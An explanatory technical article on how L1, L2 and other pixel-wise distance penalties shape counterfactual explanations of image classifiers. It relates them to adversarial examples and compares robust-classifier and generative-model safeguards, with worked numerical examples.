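# Pixel-wise distance penalties in counterfactual image explanations

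## Counterfactual images and the closeness term

A counterfactual image is an altered version of an input image that a classifier assigns to a chosen different class. Suppose a classifier sorts portraits into "smiling" and "serious" and labels one of them "serious". A search can produce an altered copy of that portrait that the classifier labels "smiling". If the only visible change is that the corners of the mouth have gone up, the classifier responded to the mouth, as its users would hope. But if the mouth looks the same and the wall behind the person has turned yellow, the users have found a fault, because the color of the wall shouldn't affect the label.

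Engineers want these images in large part to find faults in classifiers. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) examined a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars. Their edited images showed that its answer depended partly on a central view down a receding railway track. One round of retraining to remove that dependence raised average accuracy across combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, eliminating about a fifth of the errors.

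### Why the copy has to be close

A classifier would also label a photograph of any other smiling person "smiling", but that photograph would explain very little, because the hair, clothes and room would differ too, and nobody could tell which difference mattered. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, therefore defines a counterfactual to x as an input at minimal distance from x among all those that get a different output. A more distant input shows only that some combination of changes is sufficient to change the output. In his example, a bank's model refuses a woman's loan application. If her gender is switched to male in the closest alternative application that the model would accept, the model still accepts it, because it ignores gender. But an applicant who receives this version as an explanation will conclude that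 gender was among the reasons for the refusal.

Which counterfactual is closest depends on how one measures distance. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give a case where the smallest change is a poor explanation. A face is already borderline between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to unrelated pixels will switch the label, and by most measures they are a smaller change than moving the mouth, but a person learns more from seeing the mouth move.

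### The objective and its two forms

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. If x is the original list and x′ is the altered one, the search has to find all 150,528 numbers in x′.

The usual recipe comes from a law-review article about automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to tell a refused applicant something like: your income was £30,000, and at £45,000 you would have got the loan. They looked for the "closest possible world" with the other outcome by minimising

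λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, y′ is the output they want, and d is a distance. The first part is the classification loss, which falls to zero when the output hits the target. The second part is the closeness term. The procedure is to solve for x′, raise λ, and solve again until the output is near enough to y′. Such searches can get stuck in a poor local solution, so they started from several random points and kept the best result.

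Image researchers have kept the formula. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, state it with a general classification loss in place of the squared error and λ in the same position. Others attach λ to the distance, among them Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*. The solutions are the same up to replacing λ by 1/λ, but the knob turns the other way. In the 2017 version a larger λ pushes harder towards the target class; with λ on the distance, a larger λ holds the copy nearer to the original. Anyone who inherits a configuration file should check which term the weight multiplies. From here on it multiplies the distance, and this arrangement is the penalty form:

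minimise L(x′) + λ · d(x, x′)

with L for the classification loss.

The trouble with λ is that its value means nothing by itself. The same weight may leave one picture almost as it was and let another change a great deal, depending on how steeply the class score responds in each. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, give this as their reason for using a hard limit instead, a version they take from *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020). In this budget form the search maximises the probability of the target class over all x′ with

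d(x, x′) ≤ ε, every value between 0 and 1.

The limit ε is a distance, so one can work out beforehand what it allows.

The penalty and budget forms are nearly equivalent, and people often treat them as interchangeable. If ε is set to the distance between the original and the image the penalty form returns, no other image within that distance can have a lower loss, since its total would then have been lower too. Every penalty solution is therefore also a budget solution, but a budget solution may not be a penalty solution for any λ. For example, there might be only three candidates: the original with loss 10, an image at distance 5 with loss 8, and an image at distance 10 with loss 0. A budget of 5 returns the middle image, but no λ does, because the middle image has a lower total than the original only when λ is below 0.4 and a lower total than the far image only when λ is above 1.6. Lowering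 λ gradually therefore makes the output jump from the original straight to the far image. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) also names stability as a major concern with the penalty approach.

The budget form maximizes the classifier's confidence in the new class within the limit ε, so the search usually keeps altering the image after the classification has changed. A counterfactual in Freiesleben's strict sense changes the image only as far as needed to change the classification. The budget form can approximate this if ε is lowered until the classification only just changes.

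### L1, L2 and the Lp family

That leaves d. The usual choices belong to one family, the Lp distances:

d(x, x′) = (Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the L1 or Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences. With p = 2, it is the L2 or Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. If one value changes by 0.3, another by 0.4 and the rest stay the same, the L1 distance is 0.7 and the L2 distance is 0.5. Values of p between 1 and 2 give distances between these two, such as about 0.56 for p = 1.5.

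On images these are pixel-wise distances, calculated by adding up a contribution from the difference at each position. They don't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves every Lp distance between them unchanged.

### What the distance did to tables of named variables

Wachter and colleagues used tables rather than images in their experiments, and readers can see the effects of the choice of distance row by row.

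Their first case was a law-school data set. A small neural network predicted a student's first-year grade from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score, where 0 meant an average result. For each of five students, they asked what would have to differ for the prediction to be 0. They tried the squared Euclidean distance on the raw numbers, the same distance with each squared difference divided by that variable's standard deviation, and an L1 distance with each difference divided by the variable's median absolute deviation. Two of the students, whose recorded race stayed the same throughout, serve as examples.

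| | Second student: GPA, exam | Fifth student: GPA, exam |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.7, 48.0 | 2.7, 18.3 |
| Squared L2, raw numbers | −1.6, 45.9 | 8.4, 20.6 |
| Squared L2, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5, 33.1 | 2.9, 34.1 |
| L1, scaled by median absolute deviation | 3.7, 32.4 | 2.7, 34.9 |

A GPA of 8.4 is absurd on a scale that normally ends around 4, and −1.6 is even less plausible. The squared distance nevertheless favors such values. For the fifth student, the raw squared distance to (8.4, 20.6) is 5.7² + 2.3², about 38. The sensible answer in the last row, which leaves the GPA alone and raises the exam score by 16.6, lies at a squared distance of about 276. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones that add up to the same total, so the change spreads over both variables. And because GPA has a much smaller range than exam scores, even an enormous change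 in GPA adds little to the distance.

Rescaling fixed most of this. Suppose five applicants have incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 200 thousand pounds. The median is 30. The distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 170, and their median, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 10. A rise from £30,000 to £45,000 then counts as a distance of 15/10 = 1.5. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about 69, nearly all of it due to the one rich applicant, which is why Wachter and colleagues preferred the MAD. Dividing by either puts variables with different units on a common scale, where a change is large if it is large compared with how much people ordinarily differ.

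The L1 distance added sparsity, meaning that most variables keep their values. In the last row the GPA does not change, and this held for all five students. This gain is smaller than the one from rescaling, which had already reduced 8.4 to 2.9. Both the norm and the scaling change between the third and fourth rows, so results from five students cannot show how much of the difference is due to L1.

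The second case was a model of diabetes risk with eight inputs, trained on records of women of Pima heritage. The counterfactuals showed what changes would give a risk score of 0.5, using the MAD-weighted L1 distance and capping variables to the range in the training data. Two of the three printed answers change only the serum insulin level, and the third changes insulin and plasma glucose. There is no Euclidean run for comparison, so this case does not test why so few inputs changed.

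In the law-school table, the counterfactuals for the two Black students changed race to white as well as changing the exam score, which showed that the network's prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not show race was irrelevant to the predictions for these students, since a counterfactual reveals only some of the factors a decision depends on. Similarly, a model's prediction may still depend on lighting even if a counterfactual image leaves the lighting unchanged.

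### Why pixels have no such scale

The rescaling corrected a mismatch of units in the law-school table, but pixels already share a unit, so images don't have this mismatch. One can still compute a MAD for each of the 150,528 positions. In a set of centred digits on black backgrounds, however, the positions near the border are black in almost every image, so their MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. In ordinary photographs, any object can appear anywhere, so neighbouring positions vary by about the same amount and the division has little effect.

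Individual pixel positions have no fixed meaning. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that people can understand and argue about income, grade average or body-mass index, but not the redness of one particular pixel. The things people would name in a picture are spread over many pixels, and over different pixels in each picture. With tabular data, one can divide a change in income by how much incomes vary, but an image has no column for "smile" or "direction of the light" whose variation could be used in this way. Wachter and colleagues wanted more research on the structure of natural images before anyone relied on counterfactuals for them.

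Their tables contain a small version of a further problem. The data coded race as 0 or 1, and the unconstrained search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0, which describe nobody. They fixed it by forcing the variable to 0 or 1 and keeping the closer result. Images offer far more room for this. Nearly every list of 150,528 numbers looks like static, and the lists that look like real images of the kind in question form a thin set, the data manifold. A search that knows only a loss and a pixel-wise distance can easily step off it. Often it returns an adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that people see no relevant difference, yet the classifier changes its answer. (The objective is the same one, and Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which the two kinds of search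 are equivalent.)

Some researchers deal with this by explaining a robust classifier, one trained to keep its answer under small worst-case pixel changes. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* calls such robustness necessary for counterfactuals made directly in pixels. Others use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images resembling its training images. Many generative models work from a short code, and the space of possible codes is called the latent space. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, treat the set of images reachable from those codes as the data manifold. They warn that searching over codes often leads to implausible images or adversarial examples. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. To make a counterfactual, a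 program typically adds noise to the original image, then removes it while steering towards the target class.

Two scores recur in the evaluations. The flip rate is the share of searches that end in an image the classifier assigns to the target class. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, here usually the originals and their counterfactuals, and is lower when the sets are more alike. Boreiko and colleagues note that a method that changes almost nothing does best on FID. Because any method can improve its FID by changing the class less successfully, and vice versa, *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) varies the strength of the edit and plots success at changing the class against FID as a curve.

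Pixel-wise distances also serve as evaluation scores. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) measures proximity by L1, and *DocVCE* (2025) reports L1 and L2 alongside a perceptual measure. A method that leaves pixel distances out of its search can therefore still score worse for any edit that changes most of the image.

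## Which changes L1 and L2 select

A linear classifier is simple enough that one can work out the closest counterfactual with pencil and paper, and the result shows which changes each distance selects. Such a classifier multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the products and assigns the target class if the total, the score, reaches a threshold. Let w be the list of weights and δ = x′ − x the change to the image. If the original falls short of the threshold by m, the change has to satisfy

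w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … = m

and the closest counterfactual is the δ with the smallest Lp distance that does so. (In the small examples that follow, a "pixel" is a single value between 0 and 1.)

### The cheapest change

Take p greater than 1 first. The Lp distance is smallest where the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ is smallest, so one can leave out the root. Suppose the score still has to rise by a tiny amount s and pixel i alone has to supply it. That pixel must move by a further s/|wᵢ|, which adds p·|δᵢ|^(p−1)·s/|wᵢ| to the sum. At the minimum this extra cost is the same for every pixel. If it weren't, one could take a little change away from an expensive pixel, give a little to a cheap one, and reach the same score at a smaller distance. So |δᵢ|^(p−1) has to be proportional to |wᵢ|, which means

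|δᵢ| ∝ |wᵢ|^(1/(p−1))

Each pixel value changes in the direction of its weight's sign, and m sets the overall size of the change. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the same solution in closed form. Its distance is m/‖w‖_q, where q = p/(p−1) and ‖w‖_q is the Lq formula applied to the weights. For L2, q is also 2.

The exponent 1/(p−1) determines how strongly the change concentrates on the pixels with the largest weights. It is 1 for L2, so each pixel changes in proportion to its weight, and 2 for L1.5. At p = 1.1 it is 10, and a pixel with twice the weight of another changes 1,024 times as much. The formula breaks down at p = 1, but the argument behind it still holds. Changing the score by s through pixel i adds s/|wᵢ| to the penalty, however much that pixel has already changed, so the whole change goes to the pixel with the largest absolute weight.

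With four pixels, weights w = (4, 2, 2, 1) and a shortfall of m = 5, the answers are:

| Distance minimised | Change to the four pixels | Its L1 distance | Its L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| L1.5 | 0.99, 0.25, 0.25, 0.06 | 1.54 | 1.05 |
| L1 | 1.25, 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

All three raise the score by exactly 5. The L1 answer changes a single pixel, while the L2 answer changes every pixel, even the last one, which has hardly any influence.

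### Pixels that run out of room

The last row of the table isn't a valid image, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and no pixel can rise by 1.25. Suppose the first pixel starts at 0.5, so it can rise by at most 0.5, and the others start at 0. The L1 search then raises the first pixel by 0.5 for 2 points of score, the second by the full 1.0 for another 2, and the third by 0.5 for the last point. The change is (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). (The second and third pixels have equal weights, so any other allowed split of the 1.5 between them would give the same L1 distance.) With the same cap, the L2 change is about (0.5, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33). L2 still changes all four pixels, but L1 now changes three, and the two answers look more alike than before.

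Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, proved the general rule for the budget form. For a linear score, the best change within an L1 budget ε pushes the highest-weight pixels to their limits one after another until the budget runs out, and the last one moves only part of the way. If pixel values are random, each pixel has on average half a unit of room, so the expected number of changed pixels is a little more than 2ε. With their budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, that is about 24 of the 3,072 values in each small photograph. Boreiko and colleagues give the corresponding rule for p above 1, in which each pixel changes by the amount in the formula above or by all the room it has, whichever is less.

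A search treats a nonlinear neural network as linear at every step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the network near the current image with a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient, the rates at which the score changes with each pixel. They take the smallest step to the boundary of that classifier, compute a new gradient and repeat until the label changes. Because the gradient changes with the image, the final change combines several different steps and can alter more pixels than any single step would.

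### Few strong changes or many faint ones

An L2 penalty on pixel differences favours faint changes, which may cover the whole image, so the claim that pixel penalties favour small, local edits, though often made, is wrong for L2. An L1 penalty favours strong changes to a few pixels. These form a local edit, such as a change to a mouth, only if the pixels that most affect the classifier's output happen to lie together, because a pixel-wise distance does not depend on which pixels are neighbours.

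Both distances heavily penalize large coherent changes. If two of the four weights become negative, so that w = (4, −2, 2, −1), the smallest L1 and L2 distances that reach the required score are still 1.25 and 1.00, since each pixel can move in whichever direction helps. A uniform brightening raises every pixel by the same amount t, so the contributions partly cancel and the score rises by only 3t. The required t is 1.67, which gives distances of 6.67 in L1 and 3.33 in L2, and pixel values limited to between 0 and 1 can't rise that much. A change whose pattern comes from the scene has to move pixels that contribute nothing to the new label or work against it, and all of them add to the distance.

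The "few, strong" half of the rule needs care, because an L1 budget fixes the total change but not how the search divides it among the pixels. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) took three published L1 attacks, which are searches for adversarial examples, and capped how far any single value could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and data set, caps of at most 32/255 kept a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the median peak change fell by 80%. They also measured how widely the change was spread by dividing the squared L1 distance by the squared L2 distance. This ratio is 1 for the L1 answer in the table above and 3.24 for the L2 answer. In their experiments, its median nearly tripled.

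In one of these runs on ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 changed its answer for 89% of images without a cap and for 85% with a cap of 4/255. Using the full L1 budget of 20 under that cap requires altering at least 1,275 values, whereas an uncapped attack could use it all on a few dozen. So L1 leads to a few extreme pixels when a few weights are much larger than the rest. When many weights are nearly as large, or the budget is more than the flip requires, spreading the change over many pixels is almost as effective.

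The cap has to be enforced during the search. Shirian and colleagues also tried clipping the finished L1 changes, but the success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower than when they enforced the cap at every step, because clipping removes changes without making up for them elsewhere. The suitable cap varied between attacks and between networks, and it varied more among robust classifiers, so a value that works for one model may not work for another.

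Another way to avoid the extremes is to use a p between 1 and 2. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, ran attacks for values of p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, on convolutional and transformer networks and four image sets. To make the comparison fair, they set each budget so that the network's accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. They scored each change on how concentrated it was in a few pixels and on its smoothness, which is roughly how little blurring alters it. Neither 1 nor 2 was the best choice in most cases, and values from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise. In the formula above, those values correspond to exponents between 3.3 and 2. However, a change can score well on both measures and still mean nothing to a viewer.

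### Why the L2 answer can be invisible

The L2 answer would be easy to see in the four-pixel example, but in a real image it is hard to see because the change is spread over many more inputs. Suppose a linear classifier takes 150,528 values, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and the shortfall is again 5. The L2 answer moves every value by 5/(0.01 × 150,528), or about 0.0033. An ordinary image file stores each value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so each change is smaller than the smallest step the file can record. The L2 distance is 1.29.

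If the whole change is confined to a patch of 40 by 20 pixels, about the size of a mouth, only 2,400 values can change. If all their weights happened to point the right way, each value would have to move by 0.21, which anyone would notice. The L1 distance is 500 for both this change and the invisible one, so with equal weights an L1 search does not favour either. The L2 distance of the patch is 10.2, eight times that of the invisible change. L2 penalises a change for being confined to a mouth, and the penalty grows with the square root of the number of other values the search could have used instead.

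Measurements on early networks fit this picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 size of the smallest change they could find by the L2 size of the image. The average ratio was 11% and 20% for two classifiers of handwritten digits, 2% to 3% for two CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.27% and 0.19% for two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. This isn't a clean test of the square-root argument, because the networks and tasks differ as well as the number of inputs. If typical pixel values are around 0.5, a ratio of 0.2% means a typical change of about 0.001, a quarter of the smallest step in an image file. Rounding may undo a change this small, so anyone who saves such a counterfactual should run the classifier again on the saved file.

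Those networks are more than ten years old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In Shirian and colleagues' experiments, an L1 budget of 20 on ImageNet equals moving 20 of the 150,528 values from one end of the scale to the other. Without any cap, the three attacks changed ResNet-50's answer for 86% to 90% of the images it had classified correctly, and the transformer ViT-B/16's answer for 64% to 76%.

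### An exact test on handwritten digits

With a neural network, nobody knows whether a search has found the closest counterfactual or stopped at a poor local solution, so a strange result might come from the search. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, avoided this uncertainty by using a classifier for which they could find the closest counterfactual exactly. An oblique decision tree sends an image through a series of forks. At each fork, it computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and goes left or right depending on the sign. Each path ends at a leaf, which has a class label. The images that reach a given leaf satisfy a short list of linear conditions, so standard solvers can find the one nearest to the original image under L1 or L2. The program repeats this for every leaf with the target label and keeps the nearest image overall.

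They trained such a tree on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, where it misclassified 5.2% of the test images. Then they searched for the closest image that the tree would classify as another digit. As in the linear example, L1 changed a few pixels by a lot and L2 changed most pixels by a little. In both cases the pixel positions looked arbitrary and the result was barely distinguishable from the original, so a "2" that the tree now classified as a "0" still looked like a "2".

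The changes needed were small. The average L1 distance was 2.85, less than that of turning three pixels from black to white. The average squared L2 distance was 0.63, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by about seven grey levels out of 255. These distances are exact minima, so a better optimiser could not have found smaller changes.

They then tried a distance that takes neighbouring pixels into account. It is the squared L2 distance, reduced when adjacent pixels change in the same direction. For example, raising four separate pixels by 0.5 each gives a distance of 1.0, but raising four pixels in a square block by the same amount gives 0.5. They also restricted the search to only adding ink, or only erasing it. The changes gathered into small groups of strokes, but the pictures still looked like the original digit.

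Only searching among real images produced a recognisable target digit. This search took the nearest image in the data that the tree assigned to the target class. The average squared L2 distance was 53.5, about 85 times that of the computed answer. The search sometimes failed because the tree misclassifies some images, so the nearest image it classified as "0" could be another digit.

### One search under two names

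Browne and Swift write counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as the same formula: find the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to the classifier assigning x′ to a class y′ different from the original y. Early work on adversarial examples used L2 for d, and Wachter and colleagues used an L1 distance, but a program that solves one problem also solves the other. Wachter and colleagues wrote that the smallest label-changing alteration in *DeepFool* is "a counterfactual by a different name", and they counted this as an advantage because they could borrow efficient search methods from that field. Pawelczyk and colleagues later derived upper bounds on the distance between the solutions that popular counterfactual and adversarial methods produce.

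If counterfactuals and adversarial examples share a formula, something else must distinguish them, and researchers disagree on what. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada point to the motive for keeping changes small, which is that changes are costly for counterfactuals and that the attacker wants to avoid detection for adversarial examples. Freiesleben finds two formal differences: an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly, and the definitions differ in how strictly they require closeness to the original input. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead distinguishes the two by imperceptibility. Its training method takes both from a single search, and the adversarial example is the most strongly altered version along the way that stays within a small limit.

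The two criteria can give different verdicts. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a smiling face "serious", and faint noise switches the label to "smiling". The altered image is not an adversarial example by the first criterion, because the new label is correct, but it is one by the second, because the change is imperceptible. Whether or not the new label is correct, a person comparing the two images learns nothing about what the classifier responds to, so imperceptibility is the more useful criterion for judging explanations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise lists as requirements that a change must not be too subtle and should ideally alter a single concept. A search that only minimises a pixel-wise distance works against the first requirement.

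### Wrong distance, impossible image or meaningless pixels

Wachter and colleagues offered two reasons why the same formula gives a useful answer about a loan and a useless one about a photograph. First, the standard work on adversarial examples used unsuitable distances, which produced small changes to many variables where a person would want large changes to a few. Second, the altered images seemed to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", so they didn't describe a possible world.

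Browne and Swift reject both. They answer the first with one-pixel attacks, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai had introduced in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Such an attack can change only one pixel, but by any amount, and it searches for the best position and colour by trial and selection. The change is as sparse as possible and often visible, yet it explains nothing. They answer the second by pointing out that people live among manipulated images, and that adversarial images have still fooled classifiers after being printed and photographed. They argue that the problem is that pixels, unlike incomes, have no meaning.

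The evidence only partly supports Browne and Swift's claim that a single pixel is enough "in the majority of cases". The one-pixel attack succeeded on 68% of the images in one version of CIFAR-10, but on 16% of ImageNet images. On the original CIFAR-10 data, the success rates for three networks were 23%, 35% and 31%, according to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023). Image size probably matters, since one pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 picture and a far smaller share of an ImageNet photograph. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) adds that a network vulnerable to ordinary attacks may withstand one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

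However, even if they are not a majority, a modest number of sparse changes that explain nothing is enough to refute the claim that sparse changes explain. The digit experiment is stronger evidence against that claim, because its L1 answers are exact and their sparsity came from the distance itself, not from a rule that only one pixel may move. Neither result refutes the wider claim that some other distance would do better. Wachter and colleagues wrote of "the right choice of distance function", and sparsity was only one of the properties they wanted. Zaher and colleagues now report meaningful changes with a different distance, based on the features of a robust network.

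Browne and Swift's reply to the second reason is a good argument about security, because a company that runs a classifier has to expect planted images, whether or not they would occur naturally. It is a weaker argument about explanation. A photograph with carefully computed noise is possible, but a counterfactual about the noise doesn't tell anyone how the classifier treats faces. The digits also support Wachter and colleagues, since only the restriction to real images made the results recognisable. But that restriction also made the results much more distant from the original images. The nearest real "0" differs from a given "2" in slant, thickness and position as well as in shape, so the viewer is again comparing two unrelated pictures.

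Individual pixels lack meaning, but a later experiment shows that a search over pixels can still find what people would consider relevant. Boreiko and colleagues ran the same search over raw pixels, with the same pixel-wise distance (L1.5), on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on robust versions of it, so only the classifier differed. The ordinary network became highly confident in the target class although nothing resembling that class had appeared in the picture. With the robust networks, confidence rose only when the search added visible features of the target class.

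This suggests a cause that wasn't central to either side's argument. An ordinary classifier responds to faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels, and a search for the closest counterfactual will use them because changing them adds little to the distance. The result is correct about the classifier, but people can't read it. Browne and Swift are still right that a viewer has to recognise a mouth or a stripe in the changed pixels before the image explains anything. They hoped for counterfactuals about a network's internal units, such as "the image would have been labelled 'car' if the unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active", but acknowledged the obstacle that many units have no clear meaning. For example, other researchers had found one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

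### Two guards

The first standard safeguard is to explain a robust classifier. Engineers usually make one by adversarial training. At each step, a program searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to label the altured image correctly. In the linear example, the smallest L2 distance to a flip is m/‖w‖₂, which was 1.29 for the classifier with 150,528 equal weights. To make that classifier withstand every change up to an L2 distance of 3, training would have to shrink the weights relative to the margin m, and the weights it can remove with the least loss are the many that each contribute almost nothing. Once they are gone, invisible changes spread across many pixels no longer flip the label at a small L2 distance.

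The right amount of robustness has to be found by trial. Boreiko and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against L2 changes of different sizes and compared the counterfactuals. A training distance of 0.1 was too small, distances from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar, usable images, and 1.0 produced more artefacts. On ImageNet, they used networks trained to withstand L2 changes up to 3 but let the L2 search go as far as 12. The networks were not trained for changes that large, so their robustness is not guaranteed to help there and has to be judged by how the images look.

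Using a robust classifier also reduces accuracy. The robust ResNet-50 that they used for most of their counterfactuals classified 57.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 76.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Oueslati and colleagues mention the loss of accuracy too, along with the more complex training. A more basic problem arises when the classifier to be explained is already in use and isn't robust. A counterfactual made with a robust substitute describes the substitute, which may have learned to ignore the pattern that causes problems in the original.

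The second guard does not change the classifier and instead uses a generative model to keep the search among realistic images. This addresses the second complaint of Wachter and colleagues, and unlike a search through real photographs, it can produce a picture of the same person with a different mouth. Oueslati and colleagues describe how the field moved from earlier generators, which were unstable to train or gave blurry results, to diffusion models. With diffusion models, the classifier has to guide the process while the image is still noisy, and ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. One method, DiME, avoids this problem by estimating a clean image at every step, and needs about 1,800 steps per counterfactual.

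Boreiko and colleagues object that with a generative model the result depends on the generator as well as the classifier. If stripes appear on an animal, the classifier may have required them, or the generator may have added them because animals of that kind usually have stripes. A generator can also hide from the user that a classifier is vulnerable to a faint pattern never found in real photographs, because the generator will not draw that pattern.

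With either guard in place, the closeness term still determines which of the remaining changes the search returns. Boreiko and colleagues found that, on their robust ImageNet network, L1 turned single pixels unnatural, extreme colours, while L2 altered the background as well as the object.

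## What a change of lighting or viewpoint costs in pixels

For their ImageNet counterfactuals, Boreiko and colleagues limited the search to a maximum L1 distance of 400, L1.5 distance of 50 or L2 distance of 12. An L2 distance of 12 is hard to picture, so the conversions below express these limits as changes someone could make in a photo editor. The conversions are arithmetic on the three limits, not results from the paper.

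### Brightness against a patch

Brightening a picture uniformly adds the same amount c to all n of its values, so the Lp distance is c·n^(1/p). With 150,528 values, three per pixel, n^(1/p) is 150,528 for L1, about 2,830 for L1.5 and about 388 for L2. Dividing each budget by its n^(1/p) gives the largest uniform shift it allows. If only k values change, each by 0.5, the distance is 0.5·k^(1/p), so the L1, L1.5 and L2 budgets allow changes to at most 800, 1,000 and 576 values.

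| Budget | Largest uniform brightness shift, in grey levels out of 255 | Patch that can change by 0.5 in every channel |
|---|---|---|
| L1, 400 | 0.7 | about 16 × 16 pixels |
| L1.5, 50 | 4.5 | about 18 × 18 pixels |
| L2, 12 | 7.9 | about 14 × 14 pixels |

A change of 0.5 turns mid-grey into black or white, so each budget lets the search completely repaint a patch covering between 0.4% and 0.7% of the picture. The brightness shifts are tiny by comparison, and the L1 shift is smaller than one grey level, so an ordinary image file can't store it.

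People would barely see the other two. *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (2026) puts the just-noticeable difference in brightness at about 4.9 levels. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had people strengthen a change step by step and stop when the picture first looked different. When the change reduced contrast by moving every value towards mid-grey, the median person stopped at 9.5 levels on a photograph of a panda. Changes in tone therefore use up the L2 budget at about the point where people start to notice them.

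Real lighting changes are much larger. Image files store roughly the 2.2th root of the light intensity, so halving the light multiplies each stored value by about 0.73, and a mid-grey pixel drops by 34 levels. For a picture made up of mid-greys, this change is about 4 times the L2 budget, 8 times the L1.5 budget and 51 times the L1 budget.

L1 penalizes faint global changes more than L1.5 or L2 does. A uniform shift of c has the same distance as changing a fraction (c/0.5)^p of the picture by 0.5. For a shift of 10 levels, that fraction is 7.8% under L1, 2.2% under L1.5 and 0.6% under L2. An L1 search will therefore change up to 7.8% of the picture by 0.5 before it brightens the whole picture by 10 levels.

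### Moving the picture by one pixel

A small movement of the camera can produce an even larger distance. If a picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black. The distance from the original is then the largest possible for two images of this size, 150,528 in L1 and 388 in L2 (32 times the L2 budget). After a shift of one more pixel, the picture matches the original again and the distance is zero, so the distance does not measure how far the camera moved.

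Most photographs have coarser patterns. With stripes 8 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes only one pixel in eight, but the L2 distance is still 137. If a picture has just one edge, with black on the left half and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel changes one column of 224 pixels, or 672 values, from one extreme to the other. The distances are 672 in L1, 77 in L1.5 and 26 in L2, all over budget. An edge with half that contrast fits the L1 and L1.5 budgets, at 336 and 38, but slightly exceeds the L2 budget, at 13.0. Soft, foggy scenes can shift further within the budgets because neighbouring pixels differ less.

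Researchers who compare images for other purposes have long known that barely visible changes can greatly affect pixel-wise distances. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, note that shifting an image by one pixel significantly changes its mean squared error to other images and even to its own unshifted version. *E-LPIPS* (2019) calls the one-pixel shift a classic example and says that changes of intensity, small rotations and slight blur can also make L1 and L2 distances increase sharply, though people hardly see them.

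### How far pixel distances depart from human judgement

Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, used a database of digitally distorted images to find how strong a distortion has to be before people can detect it. They then calculated how far a photograph has to turn, move or grow before its root mean squared error (the L2 distance divided by the square root of n) reaches the equivalent level. On ImageNet photographs, a rotation of 0.19 degrees was enough, whereas people needed 3.6 degrees to notice. For sideways movement, the threshold was 0.036 degrees of visual angle for the error and 0.23 for people, and for enlargement it was 0.8% and 3%. The pixel-wise error did better on changes in the colour of the light, where only one of the five other measures tested came closer to human thresholds on ImageNet.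 None of those five matched people on every transformation.

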